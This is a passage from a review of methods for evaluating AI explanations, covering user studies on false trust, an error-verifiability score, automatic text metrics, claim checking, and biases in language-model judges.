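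Scores on the full questionnaire correlated at 0.56 with trust in the agent, 0.43 with how socially competent it seemed and 0.15 with the number of questions people got right. Silva and colleagues take the first two as support for their questionnaire, but the same pattern would appear if people who liked the agent gave it high marks for everything. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) similarly found that ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust and other qualities mostly rose and fell together across 30 scenarios. Perhaps good explanations are good in many ways at once, or perhaps raters form one overall impression and report it several times. Internal consistency would be high in either case, so it doesn't show which is true.

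### Whom to ask, and what to compare

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to choose raters based on who will use the explanation. They follow an older distinction in which task experts judge an explanation's quality within the task and laypeople judge more general qualities. According to a review cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), satisfaction ratings are more useful when they come from experts, since a layperson's satisfaction may be weak evidence of quality.

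Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's explanation with one that a person wrote. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that people explain the same decision in different ways. Two people labelling hate speech may give different labels and reasons because of their backgrounds and values. Trained specialists, such as lawyers, can also disagree. Comparing a model's explanation with a single reference text therefore penalises valid explanations that differ from it.

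Another option is to show people two explanations, or two systems, and ask which is better. Nobody has to decide what counts as a 4, so it doesn't matter that some raters are stricter than others. But the result is only a ranking, and the preferred one may still be poor. People's preferences can also depend on what they are doing when they state them, as an experiment about food shows.

### When people prefer the less useful explanation

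Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed 65 people photographs of meals and asked them to decide whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended answers, 75% of which were correct. For half of each person's session, the AI explained its recommendations by listing the main ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half it showed four photographs of meals it had identified as similar.

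People preferred the ingredient lists. Trust averaged 3.68 out of 5 with the lists and 3.44 with the photographs, and 68% called the AI with the lists more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists. When it was right, they did about equally well with either (78% and 81%). Because the AI was usually right, the 15-point gap on its errors came to only about 1.5 points over all the questions. A researcher who looked only at ratings and overall accuracy would have chosen the lists.

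In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own. Of these, 62% preferred the photographs, and accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the difference. People who predict an AI's decision have to study its explanation, so they like the one that takes less work. People who make their own decision can skip the explanation, and may then find an AI more competent if its explanation looks demanding. When 11 more people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations. The group was small, but the result suggests that thinking aloud, a standard interview method, can change the ratings it is meant to help explain.

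The explanations in that study were mostly lists and pictures. Shymanski and colleagues tested written explanations of when Americans should start claiming their Social Security pension to collect the most money. They divided 189 people into three equal groups. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best claiming age after each one. One group also received explanations of how the best age depends on a person's circumstances. Another received "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but add nothing new, and the last group received none. Everyone then solved ten more cases without help, for money.

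People found the empty explanations as satisfying as the informative ones. But those given informative explanations earned significantly larger bonuses than those given empty ones or none, and people given empty explanations did no better than people given none. The evidence is slightly weaker for the distance between the chosen and the best filing age, where the informative group clearly beat the empty-explanation group, but its lead over the group without explanations could have been chance (p = 0.07). Because the researchers wrote the explanations to match a known calculator, the study shows that satisfaction ratings can fail to reflect a difference in content that matters, but not how often real systems produce empty explanations.

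### Confidence in wrong answers

A bigger worry is that an explanation makes people more willing to accept a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on people who could follow an explanation but could rarely check the answer themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

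| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, though their results are more favourable to explanations than that suggests. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points and of right answers by 14, so people became a little better at telling them apart. "False trust", which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47%. Each group judged only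 about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 5 points is about five judgements.

The arguments for and against look best, since people accepted clearly fewer wrong answers only with this format. It gives readers reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to believe it. For the heart-disease model, the explanation would present the evidence against the diagnosis alongside the chest pain and the cholesterol. Ratings would not have identified the useful formats here either. Participants rated the full reasoning and its summary least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, yet those who saw the full reasoning judged answers as accurately as any other group.

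Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured confidence directly in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, in which 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation, even though their accuracy did not rise. The explanations were language-model prose for half the puzzles and heat maps for the rest.

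In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered confidence, as they should. The models in that study are old, but the finding is about readers, so it should still hold if newer models write longer explanations. Palod and colleagues report that *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied more on both right and wrong answers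 when explanations came with them. People relied less on wrong answers when the text cited sources or contained inconsistencies.

The best counter-evidence comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. In it, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, better than the AI alone. They agreed with more of its correct answers (89.2%, compared with 62.5%), and when it was wrong they found the right answer more often (47.5%, compared with 27.5%). They also gave these explanations the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, so ratings and decisions agreed. Explanations by human experts received lower ratings and helped less.

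One plausible reason is that readers can check a written argument about a written question line by line, but have to translate a written argument about shapes before checking it. The two experiments also used different language models, so the better result may be partly due to a model that explains better. Even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

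### Scoring error verifiability

These studies report their results in different ways, and many of the figures depend on how often the AI was right. Zhu and colleagues designed their measure of error verifiability to avoid this. It requires questions with known answers and two conditions in which raters judge whether a model's answer is correct. In the answer-only condition, raters see the question and the answer. In the answer-plus-justification condition, they also see any reasoning or explanation the model shows its users.

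The score is the plain average of the raters' accuracy with the justification in four cells, which sort the answers by whether they were right and whether the answer-only judgement was correct:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{TP}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FP}}\right)$$

The subscripts classify raters' judgements of the answer alone as true or false positives or negatives. For example, FP contains the wrong answers that raters accepted when they saw no justification.

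Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. When raters see only the answers, they accept 70 of the right ones and reject 4 of the wrong ones. Then they see the justifications, which are so convincing that they accept all 100 answers.

| Cell | Answer | Answer-only judgement | Answers | Judged correctly with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Right | Accepted | 70 | 70 of 70 |
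| FN | Right | Rejected | 20 | 20 of 20 |
| TN | Wrong | Rejected | 4 | 0 of 4 |
| FP | Wrong | Accepted | 6 | 0 of 6 |

The raters judge 90 of the 100 answers correctly, so their accuracy is 90%. But their score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, the same as guessing. Rejecting everything would also score 0.5. The numbers in the cells make no difference as long as no cell is empty. If the raters had accepted everything in the answer-only condition too, the FN and TN cells would be empty and there would be no score.

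Splitting the answers by answer-only judgement is meant to separate the effect of the justification from the difficulty of the question. A good justification has to correct a mistake in the FN and FP cells, but only has to avoid causing one in the TP and TN cells. The separation is imperfect because raters can score well without using the justifications. If new raters ignored them but were right 80% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated to the earlier ones, they would judge about 80% of the answers in every cell correctly and score about 0.8. A score is therefore easiest to interpret next to another one from the same raters and questions.

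### Students, model raters and stronger models

Zhu and colleagues tested people in both conditions. They used 40 answers to competition-style mathematics questions, ten for each cell according to the answer-only judgements of language models. Nineteen university students who had passed a screening test each judged eight answers without the justification and eight with it. They had no calculators or scratch paper, and none saw the same question twice. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it.

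The difference amounts to about four judgements out of roughly 150 in each condition, which is poor evidence that justifications do harm but better evidence that they didn't help these students much. The students could usually work out for themselves whether an answer was right, so a justification added little. When three language models judged the same answers without reasoning first, their accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% with the justifications. The high-school graduates in the study by Palod and colleagues, who could rarely check an answer, gained a few points. How much an explanation helps depends on what the reader can do without it, so a score from able students may not apply to people who need the explanation more.

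The study's other results all depend on judgements by language models. Zhu and colleagues used three small ones (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), whose agreement with the students was moderate at best. Based on these raters' judgements, the more accurate of the seven models tended to score lower. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, OLMo2-7B got 33% of the questions right and scored 0.765, while Qwen3 got 98% right and scored 0.516, barely above guessing. The raters could easily confirm Qwen3's right answers but almost never noticed when it was wrong. One exception to the trend was Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90% right on the same benchmark and had the highest score of all, 0.833.

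Zhu and colleagues suspect that training makes all of a model's answers more fluent and so removes clues that an answer is wrong. They followed two small models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo2-7B, through training. Between two stages, Tulu 3.1's accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 66% to 82%, while the raters' success with wrong answers they had accepted in the answer-only condition fell from 72% to 60%. For OLMo2-7B, the raters' success fell from 61% to 57%. The later stage trained the models on preferences between responses, which fits the suspicion.

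Another, less worrying explanation is that a model with 98% accuracy makes its few mistakes on the hardest questions, which small language models may be unable to judge whatever the justification. Sorting answers by a single earlier judgement corrects for this only roughly. Wrong answers are also only 2% of Qwen3's total but count for half of its score, and the benchmark sample had only 200 questions. The strongest models' low scores are therefore their least certain.

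### Rewriting explanations to expose errors

Zhu and colleagues also tried to raise the scores by rewriting the justifications without changing the answers. Changes of style did not reliably help. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler wording each lowered the score on school arithmetic for all three models they tried, by up to 0.08. Adding expressions of doubt to a model's least confident answers helped little, about as much as hedging every answer, because the models often did not recognise their own mistakes.

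Two methods helped, and both add information that the original text lacked. The one that helped with mathematics, "reflect-and-rephrase", gives a language model several other responses to the same question. The model notes where they agree and differ, then rewrites the justification to express doubt about doubtful steps. This raised the score for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks, by 0.024 to 0.083. It did not work reliably for factual questions, and in one case lowered the score by 0.069. This is probably because other responses can reveal a calculation error, but catching a false factual claim requires knowing the fact.

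For factual questions, "oracle-rephrase" uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check each claim. The rewritten text includes a visible note wherever a claim is wrong or can't be verified. Scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086. Much of the increase comes from the fact-checking, since a rater who reads that a claim is false hardly needs to evaluate the explanation.

Only language models rated the rewritten texts, so it is unclear whether people would benefit from them, though the students' results suggest that people who can already check the answer would gain little. Both methods also turn the explanation into a different kind of text. For example, if the heart-disease model gave different diagnoses on repeated runs, reflect-and-rephrase could produce an explanation that sounds suitably unsure about the chest pain. That might help a clinician catch a wrong diagnosis, but the doubt would come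 from comparing the runs and might not reflect anything that influenced the original answer.

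## What can software measure in the text itself?

A developer may have thousands of explanations to score, which is slow and expensive with human raters but quick with software. The simplest programs look for particular words, while the most elaborate ones split an explanation into separate claims and check each against evidence.

### Expected features

In feature detection, a program checks whether the text contains things a transparent explanation should include, such as the factors behind the output, a statement of uncertainty or a source. A word search for "age" would miss "because he is 62", so *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a language model instead. The model reads a story about SHAP values, which split a prediction into contributions from each input. It lists every factor the story mentions, the factor's apparent rank, and whether the story describes it as raising or lowering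 the prediction.

The next step is to compare this list with the real SHAP values. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* scores the stated values, directions and ranks separately, and measures completeness by whether the story mentions the three largest contributions. In the invented hospital example, these were age (0.20), chest pain (0.10) and cholesterol (0.05). A story that omits age, puts chest pain first and cholesterol second, and gives the correct direction for both is two-thirds complete, but both its ranks are wrong. Direction needs its own check because language models may reverse a contribution that seems counterintuitive.

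This works well because the SHAP values serve as an answer key. A self-explanation has none, so finding the word "age" in it shows only that the model mentioned age. A program can also find a feature but ignore the claim made about it. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) reports this fault in some existing metrics for product recommendations. They would treat "the battery is excellent" and "the battery is terrible" alike.

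Uncertainty is harder to detect, because a writer can express doubt without any standard phrase. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tests how models respond to documents, some of which argue for a wrong answer. A judge model, Opus 4.8, checks each response against a list of transparent behaviours and marks each one yes or no. If a response comes with written reasoning, the judge labels that separately, so a researcher can look for doubts that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer.

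Software can easily count citations, but a high count doesn't mean that the important claims are cited. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model was asked how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. It attached two citations to the word "novel" and three to the title, which was already in the question, but none to the answer, "three months".

### Readability formulas

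A readability formula needs only the text. The best known is Flesch Reading Ease, from 1948:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Most texts score between 0 and 100, and a higher score means easier reading. The heart-disease explanation ("He reports chest pain and his cholesterol is high, and both are signs of heart disease") has 16 words and 21 syllables in one sentence, so it scores about 80. It would get the same score with "low" in place of "high", or with its words in alphabetical order. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey, warns that these formulas can give misleading results.

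Readers can give higher ratings to explanations that a readability formula scores as harder to read. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 216 people rated a sample of 100 explanations of film recommendations for satisfaction, transparency and four other qualities. Their ratings tended to fall as Flesch reading ease rose (a rank correlation of −0.31) and to rise with text length (0.46). Ratings by 14 language models followed the same patterns (−0.53 and 0.51).

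People may have liked the detail and only tolerated the difficulty; correlations can't show whether they did. Nobody tested comprehension, so the formulas could still help measure it. But a developer who used reading ease to predict which explanations people would rate highly would tend to pick the wrong ones.

### Word overlap and embeddings

Other metrics compare the explanation with a reference text, usually one written by a person. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures what share of the explanation's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises explanations that are too short. ROUGE, developed for summaries, traditionally measures what share of the reference's words or word sequences also occur in the explanation.

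Suppose the reference is "Chest pain and high cholesterol point to heart disease." The sentence "Chest pain and high cholesterol rule out heart disease" shares seven of its nine words with the reference but means the opposite. "He has angina and raised lipids, which suggest coronary illness" means nearly the same as the reference, but shares only one of its ten words, "and", with it.

Embedding metrics are meant to solve the second problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text, and words with similar meanings get similar numbers. BERTScore uses a language model to compute an embedding for each word in its context. It then matches each word in the explanation to the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities, so "angina" can match "chest pain". BLEURT uses a language model trained to output a quality score for the whole text.

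The classic test of these metrics on explanations is *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021). The researchers showed 85 people three Bayesian networks, diagrams of how some events make others more or less likely. In one, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. The participants explained the diagrams in their own words, producing a collection called ExBAN. Another 56 people rated explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers used explanations with top marks on both as references and calculated how well each metric's ranking matched the human one.

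| Metric | Type | Correlation with informativeness | Correlation with clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words) | Overlap | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| BLEU-4 (up to four words) | Overlap | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | Overlap | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | Embedding | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT | Embedding | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The embedding metrics did only slightly better, and even 0.39 is a weak correlation. The best overlap metric for informativeness, BLEU-2, reached 0.33, and with only 142 explanations, the gap to BERTScore's 0.37 could easily be chance. The test was also easier for the metrics than real use would be, because Clinciu and colleagues had removed explanations that split the raters. Raters still agreed only moderately on the rest, which limits how well any metric could match their ratings.

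Raters gave "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" 7 for both qualities, and gave "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" 2 and 1.5. BLEU-1 scored the second explanation higher, 0.28 to 0.19, while BLEURT scored the first higher, 0.52 to 0.30. But BLEURT also gave the same score, 0.65, to two explanations of the sprinkler diagram that raters had given 7 and 3 for clarity.

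### What has changed since ExBAN

Later results on embeddings are mixed. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), which scored predicted actions rather than explanations, found that embedding similarity and a judge model agreed best with people. *CUS-QA* (2025), which scored answers to questions about local knowledge, found that when ranking whole systems, BERTScore agreed with people less than simple overlap did.

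*CUS-QA* also found that metrics are much better at ranking systems than at judging single answers. On text questions, overlap metrics correlated above 0.85 with human judgements of whole systems, because errors on individual answers tend to average out. For single answers, judge models did best, with correlations of around 0.6 to 0.8. A crude metric might therefore be enough for a developer choosing between two systems, but it would not be enough for an auditor checking one patient's explanation.

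A more serious objection is that similar texts can make different claims. Kabongo and Guigue tested six systems that explain product recommendations. They compared the explanations with references drawn from the buyers' own reviews, using a language model to extract opinions such as "the material feels cheap". The explanations had BERTScores of 0.81 to 0.90, but when they used a language model to check the explanations' statements, the references supported only 4 to 33% of them.

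The contrast is a little smaller than it looks. Raw BERTScores are often high even for loosely related sentences, so 0.81 is not necessarily a good score. An explanation can also describe a toy correctly but have no support in the review because the reviewer wrote about something else. Still, the BERTScores alone would not have shown how few of the statements had support.

### Scoring descriptions of systems

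Saxon, Levy and colleagues (2021) tried to compute transparency itself in *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions*. They scored descriptions of whole systems rather than explanations of particular outputs, but their approach could in principle apply to both. They divided "disclosive transparency" into style-appropriateness (whether the public could understand the description) and replicability (whether it contains enough information to rebuild the system).

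The style measure uses two versions of the language model GPT-2, one trained further on academic papers and one not. A description scores well if the ordinary version assigns it a higher probability than the academic version does. The published formula adds up this difference over all the words without dividing by the word count, so longer texts tend to get more extreme scores.

One test of replicability used the abstracts of research papers as descriptions of the papers. GPT-2 generated a full paper from each abstract, and the score was the share of the original paper's three-word sequences that appeared in the generated text, with rare sequences counting more. A second version used BERTScore to measure how closely the abstract's sentences matched those of the paper.

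Four doctoral students then rated 55 abstracts on how well they explained the system's task, how it functions, and its data. The correlations with the computed scores were:

| Computed score | Task | Function | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style-appropriateness | 0.37 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Replicability (recovered sequences) | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Replicability (sentence similarity) | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.20 |

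Saxon and colleagues conclude that the two parts capture complementary aspects of transparency. The pattern of correlations is consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. Four of the nine correlations are statistically significant by the usual test, and none would remain significant under the strictest common correction for running nine tests, although the correlation of 0.37 comes close. The students' ratings also correlated with one another at only 0.32 to 0.51.

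In a survey, ordinary readers felt they understood how a system works when the abstract explained its *task* well (a correlation of 0.40), but good explanations of how the system works made no significant difference. Saxon and colleagues call the correlation illusory, since a clear account of why people need translations doesn't explain how the translation software works.

GPT-2 is long obsolete, and newer methods have mostly dropped this kind of indirect scoring. *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, for instance, uses a much stronger model to label transparent behaviours directly.

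### Checking each claim

Apart from the comparison with SHAP values, none of the methods so far would reliably catch a fluent but made-up explanation, and readers don't reliably catch one either. In the study by Wardatzky and colleagues, people gave their highest ratings, 3.63 out of 5, to explanations from a prompt that contained neither the viewer's history nor any information about the recommender, so the writing model had to make up both. They gave their lowest ratings, 3.12, to the only explanations based on the recommender's actual path from viewer to film. People might be better at spotting made-up explanations when the recommendations are based on their own viewing.

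Claim checking splits an explanation into its smallest separate statements and tests whether evidence entails each one, meaning that the statement must be true if the evidence is. The score is the share of statements that the evidence entails. Some developers use a small model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Others use a large language model for the same test.

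Choosing a language model or an NLI model as the checker can reverse the result. Kabongo and Guigue tried both on explanations of sports products. Of the six systems, XRec had the highest share of supported statements (33%) when the language model checked them and the lowest (10%) when the NLI model did. They attribute such differences to the language model comparing each statement with the whole reference, while the NLI model compared it with one reference statement at a time. For example, "A cute sweater in cheap material" follows from two opinions in a review together, but from neither alone.

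Systems can also score well by claiming little. On mobile phone products, an old system called NRT had the highest precision as measured by the NLI model, 25%, but its explanations covered under 4% of what was in the references. Kabongo and Guigue suspect that NRT made a few statements so common that they were often right. Reporting coverage alongside precision makes this problem visible. Systems can also raise their scores easily by restating the question, as with the citations on the title of *The Choice*.

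### The MATRAG score

Mehta (2026), in *MATRAG*, combines several of these methods in a single transparency score. MATRAG is a recommender in which separate AI agents build a profile of the user, look up facts about products, reason about what to recommend and write the explanation. The score is

$$\text{Trans} = a\,\text{Faith} + b\,\text{Coher} + c\,\text{Pers}$$

where *Faith* is the share of claims that the evidence entails, *Coher* is a judge model's rating of the explanation's logic and flow, and *Pers* is the similarity between embeddings of the explanation and the user's profile. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each part counts.

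Suppose the system recommends headphones with an explanation that makes five claims:

| Claim | Where the evidence is | Entailed |
|---|---|---|
| They cancel noise | Product facts | Yes |
| They fold flat | Product facts | Yes |
| You often buy travel gear | The system's reasoning | Yes |
| The battery lasts 30 hours | Nowhere | No |
| They are comfortable on long flights | Nowhere | No |

*Faith* is 3/5, or 0.6. For the other two parts, we assume a coherence rating of 4 on the 1–5 scale, which becomes 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a similarity to the profile of 0.70. With equal weights, the score is (0.6 + 0.75 + 0.70)/3 ≈ 0.68. With other weights, it could be anything from 0.60 to 0.75. Mehta tuned the weights on human preferences but reports neither the weights nor how the coherence rating is rescaled, so nobody else can reproduce a published score exactly.

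An unsupported claim may still be true. The battery may well last 30 hours, and the product data may lack that fact. Counting an unsupported claim as supported is a more worrying error, and it can happen because the evidence includes the system's own reasoning as well as the retrieved facts. Each step of that reasoning is supposed to come with evidence, but a language model writes the steps and can guess. If the reasoning agent had guessed that the headphones are comfortable on long flights, the same claim in the explanation would count as entailed. *Faith* would rise to 0.8 and the total to 0.75, even though the system had retrieved no new fact about the headphones.

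The other two parts have little to do with how the system reached its output. An explanation can raise *Pers* by dwelling on the user's interests. Because the parts are added together, good style can make up for missing support, as in the rubrics discussed earlier.

MATRAG scored 0.856 on electronics, and the best of six competitors scored 0.738. MATRAG uses the score as feedback while it runs, which gives it an advantage, but it still reached 0.768 without the scoring module. Twelve experts also preferred its explanations, and they ranked the five systems they saw in the same order as their scores. This agreement is between averages for whole systems, which was the easy case in *CUS-QA*, and Mehta gives no correlation for single explanations. One question the experts answered was whether the explanation *seems* honest and reliable, which measures plausibility.

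### Support without cause

Mehta and many developers call the share of entailed claims "faithfulness". Lucas and colleagues describe a "faithfulness" metric that checks claims against retrieved text, and they place it under the heading "factual transparency". But entailment shows only that evidence supports a claim, not that the claim describes what caused the output.

An explanation can score well on *Faith* without saying why MATRAG recommended a product. MATRAG ranks products by a weighted sum of what similar users liked, how well the product's attributes match, and a language model's prediction. Suppose the headphones came top because similar users had bought them. An explanation that mentions only noise cancelling and the folding design would still get a perfect 1.0 for *Faith*, although neither feature put the headphones at the top.

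Software also can't tell from the text whether a model based its answer on the document it cites. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then looked for a document that matched. The answer and the citation are identical in both cases.

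van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to see what makes it add a citation. They swapped parts of its internal state between runs with a relevant and an irrelevant document. The decision seemed to depend heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, and less on the model's internal representation of the answer. A model like this could answer from memory and cite a document because it contains the right name. If the document also happened to support the answer, the citation would pass an entailment check.

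## Can a language model replace the human rater?

In many of the studies described so far, language models did part of the scoring, such as checking claims against evidence or, in GPT-4o's case, applying Rubrik alongside two experts. A judge model can apply criteria written in ordinary language, which word-overlap metrics can't do, and it costs far less than human raters. In an early test, *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) had trained assistants and the now-obsolete GPT-3.5 rate 300 explanations for informativeness and clarity. The assistants took 30 hours and cost $450, while the model took two hours and cost $2.

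GPT-3.5 matched the assistants well on a two-level scale of low and high, but poorly on the full seven-point scale. The two-level result was weaker than it looked because most of the explanations were of high quality. For explanations of hateful posts, rating every one "high" would have matched the assistants about as well as GPT-3.5 did. Today's language models are much stronger judges, but some of the evidence for them has the same weakness.

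### Setting up a judge

Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, score explanations of predictions by conventional machine-learning models. One of their published prompts concerns a customer of a telecoms company and has these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Reader persona | An end user without technical knowledge who wants a clear, simple explanation |
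| Context | The task (will this customer leave?), the type of model (logistic regression), its prediction ("stay", with probability 0.904) and some of the customer's data |
| Explanation | Three sets of changes to the data that would reverse the prediction |
| Criteria | Eight, each with a one-sentence question |
| Scale | 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent), with 4 as neutral |
| Answer format | Eight whole numbers, then a justification of at most 15 words for each |

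Each of these choices can change the scores. In this prompt the scores come before the justifications, so unless the model reasons beforehand, writing the justifications cannot improve the scores. That could matter a lot, since Zhu and colleagues' judges barely agreed with people about mathematics answers until the judges could reason before scoring. The judge must also give all eight scores in one answer. Its instructions are to treat the criteria independently, but the early scores are already in the text when it produces the later ones, and may pull them up or down.

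Even the order in which a rubric lists its score options affects a model's ratings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when a rubric's five options were shuffled, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first one listed too often and Gemma-3-27B the last. Rotating the options and averaging the results removes this bias. It improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other four.

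A developer can instead ask the judge which of two texts is better. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), comparisons matched human scores better than ratings did, but recalibrating the ratings removed this advantage. The judge's ratings had put the papers in about the right order, but at the wrong points on the scale. Recalibration requires some human scores, so a developer who sets a pass mark still needs some human raters.

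Running a prompt several times shows how much the scores vary by chance. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* had three language models label each of 24 explanations of software failures 12 times. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast gave the same label all 12 times for 83 to 100% of the explanations, depending on the criterion. GPT-5-mini did so for only 33 to 38%. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues chose the settings that make GPT-5.4's output least random, but left repeated runs for future work.

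Scores from several judges can also be combined. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept the lower of their two scores, on the grounds that overrating a false explanation is worse than underrating an incomplete one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined scores for descriptions were only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than those from GPT-5.4 alone.

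### Length, order and authorship

Judge models often favour longer texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judge models compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner. A longer summary may contain more information, so the researchers had the models that wrote the summaries rewrite them until the lengths nearly matched. The slightly longer summary then won only about 57%.

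Not every judge favours longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which one was padded with filler. Three judges, including a Llama model, favoured the padded answer, while Claude leaned towards the shorter one and GPT-4o was neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all the judges usually chose the longer one, as they should. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on one common benchmark, but warns against assuming the same for other rubrics or tasks. Developers therefore have to test their own judge, for example by padding some explanations and checking whether the scores rise.

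Comparing the judge's ratings with people's may not reveal a bias toward longer explanations. Wardatzky and colleagues found that people also gave higher ratings to longer explanations of film recommendations, so a judge with the same bias would agree with them more.

The order in which a judge sees two texts can also affect its verdict. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot answers that contain advertising, eight judges compared pairs of answers in one order and then in the other. On average, 31% of their verdicts were inconsistent, and the rate was 24% for the most consistent judge. *Reliability without Validity* reports much smaller order effects for some recent models. The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, but *Judging the Judges* found that this lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a set of deliberately misleading pairs.

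Judges may also favour their own text, which would be a serious problem if a model scored its own explanations. This preference is hard to measure because a model's own text may actually be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided differences in writing style by having ten models select story ingredients from a fixed list. The models then rated all the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, but the models with the best selections also got high scores from the other judges. Once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average preference fell to 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

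Judges may also pick their own wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer to the same question from a similarly capable model. It counts only the excess as self-preference. Chae and colleagues cite an estimate that uncertainty about hard questions accounts for almost 90% of the self-preference that earlier studies measured. The rest may be real bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that adjusted for quality and still found that judges favour models from their own family. In the study by Khan and colleagues, each judge scored its own model's task descriptions slightly higher than the other judge did (0.73 against 0.67 for GPT-5.4, and 0.90 against 0.85 for Gemini), but both judges ranked the four models in the same order.

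Labels had a clearer effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either their own or another language model's, whether or not this was true. Selections averaged 4.9 when labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labelled as another model's, and all ten judges showed this preference. The true author made no measurable difference. Hiding the author from the judge is therefore an easy precaution, and other labels in a prompt may also bias scores.

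### XAI-Arena's transparency score

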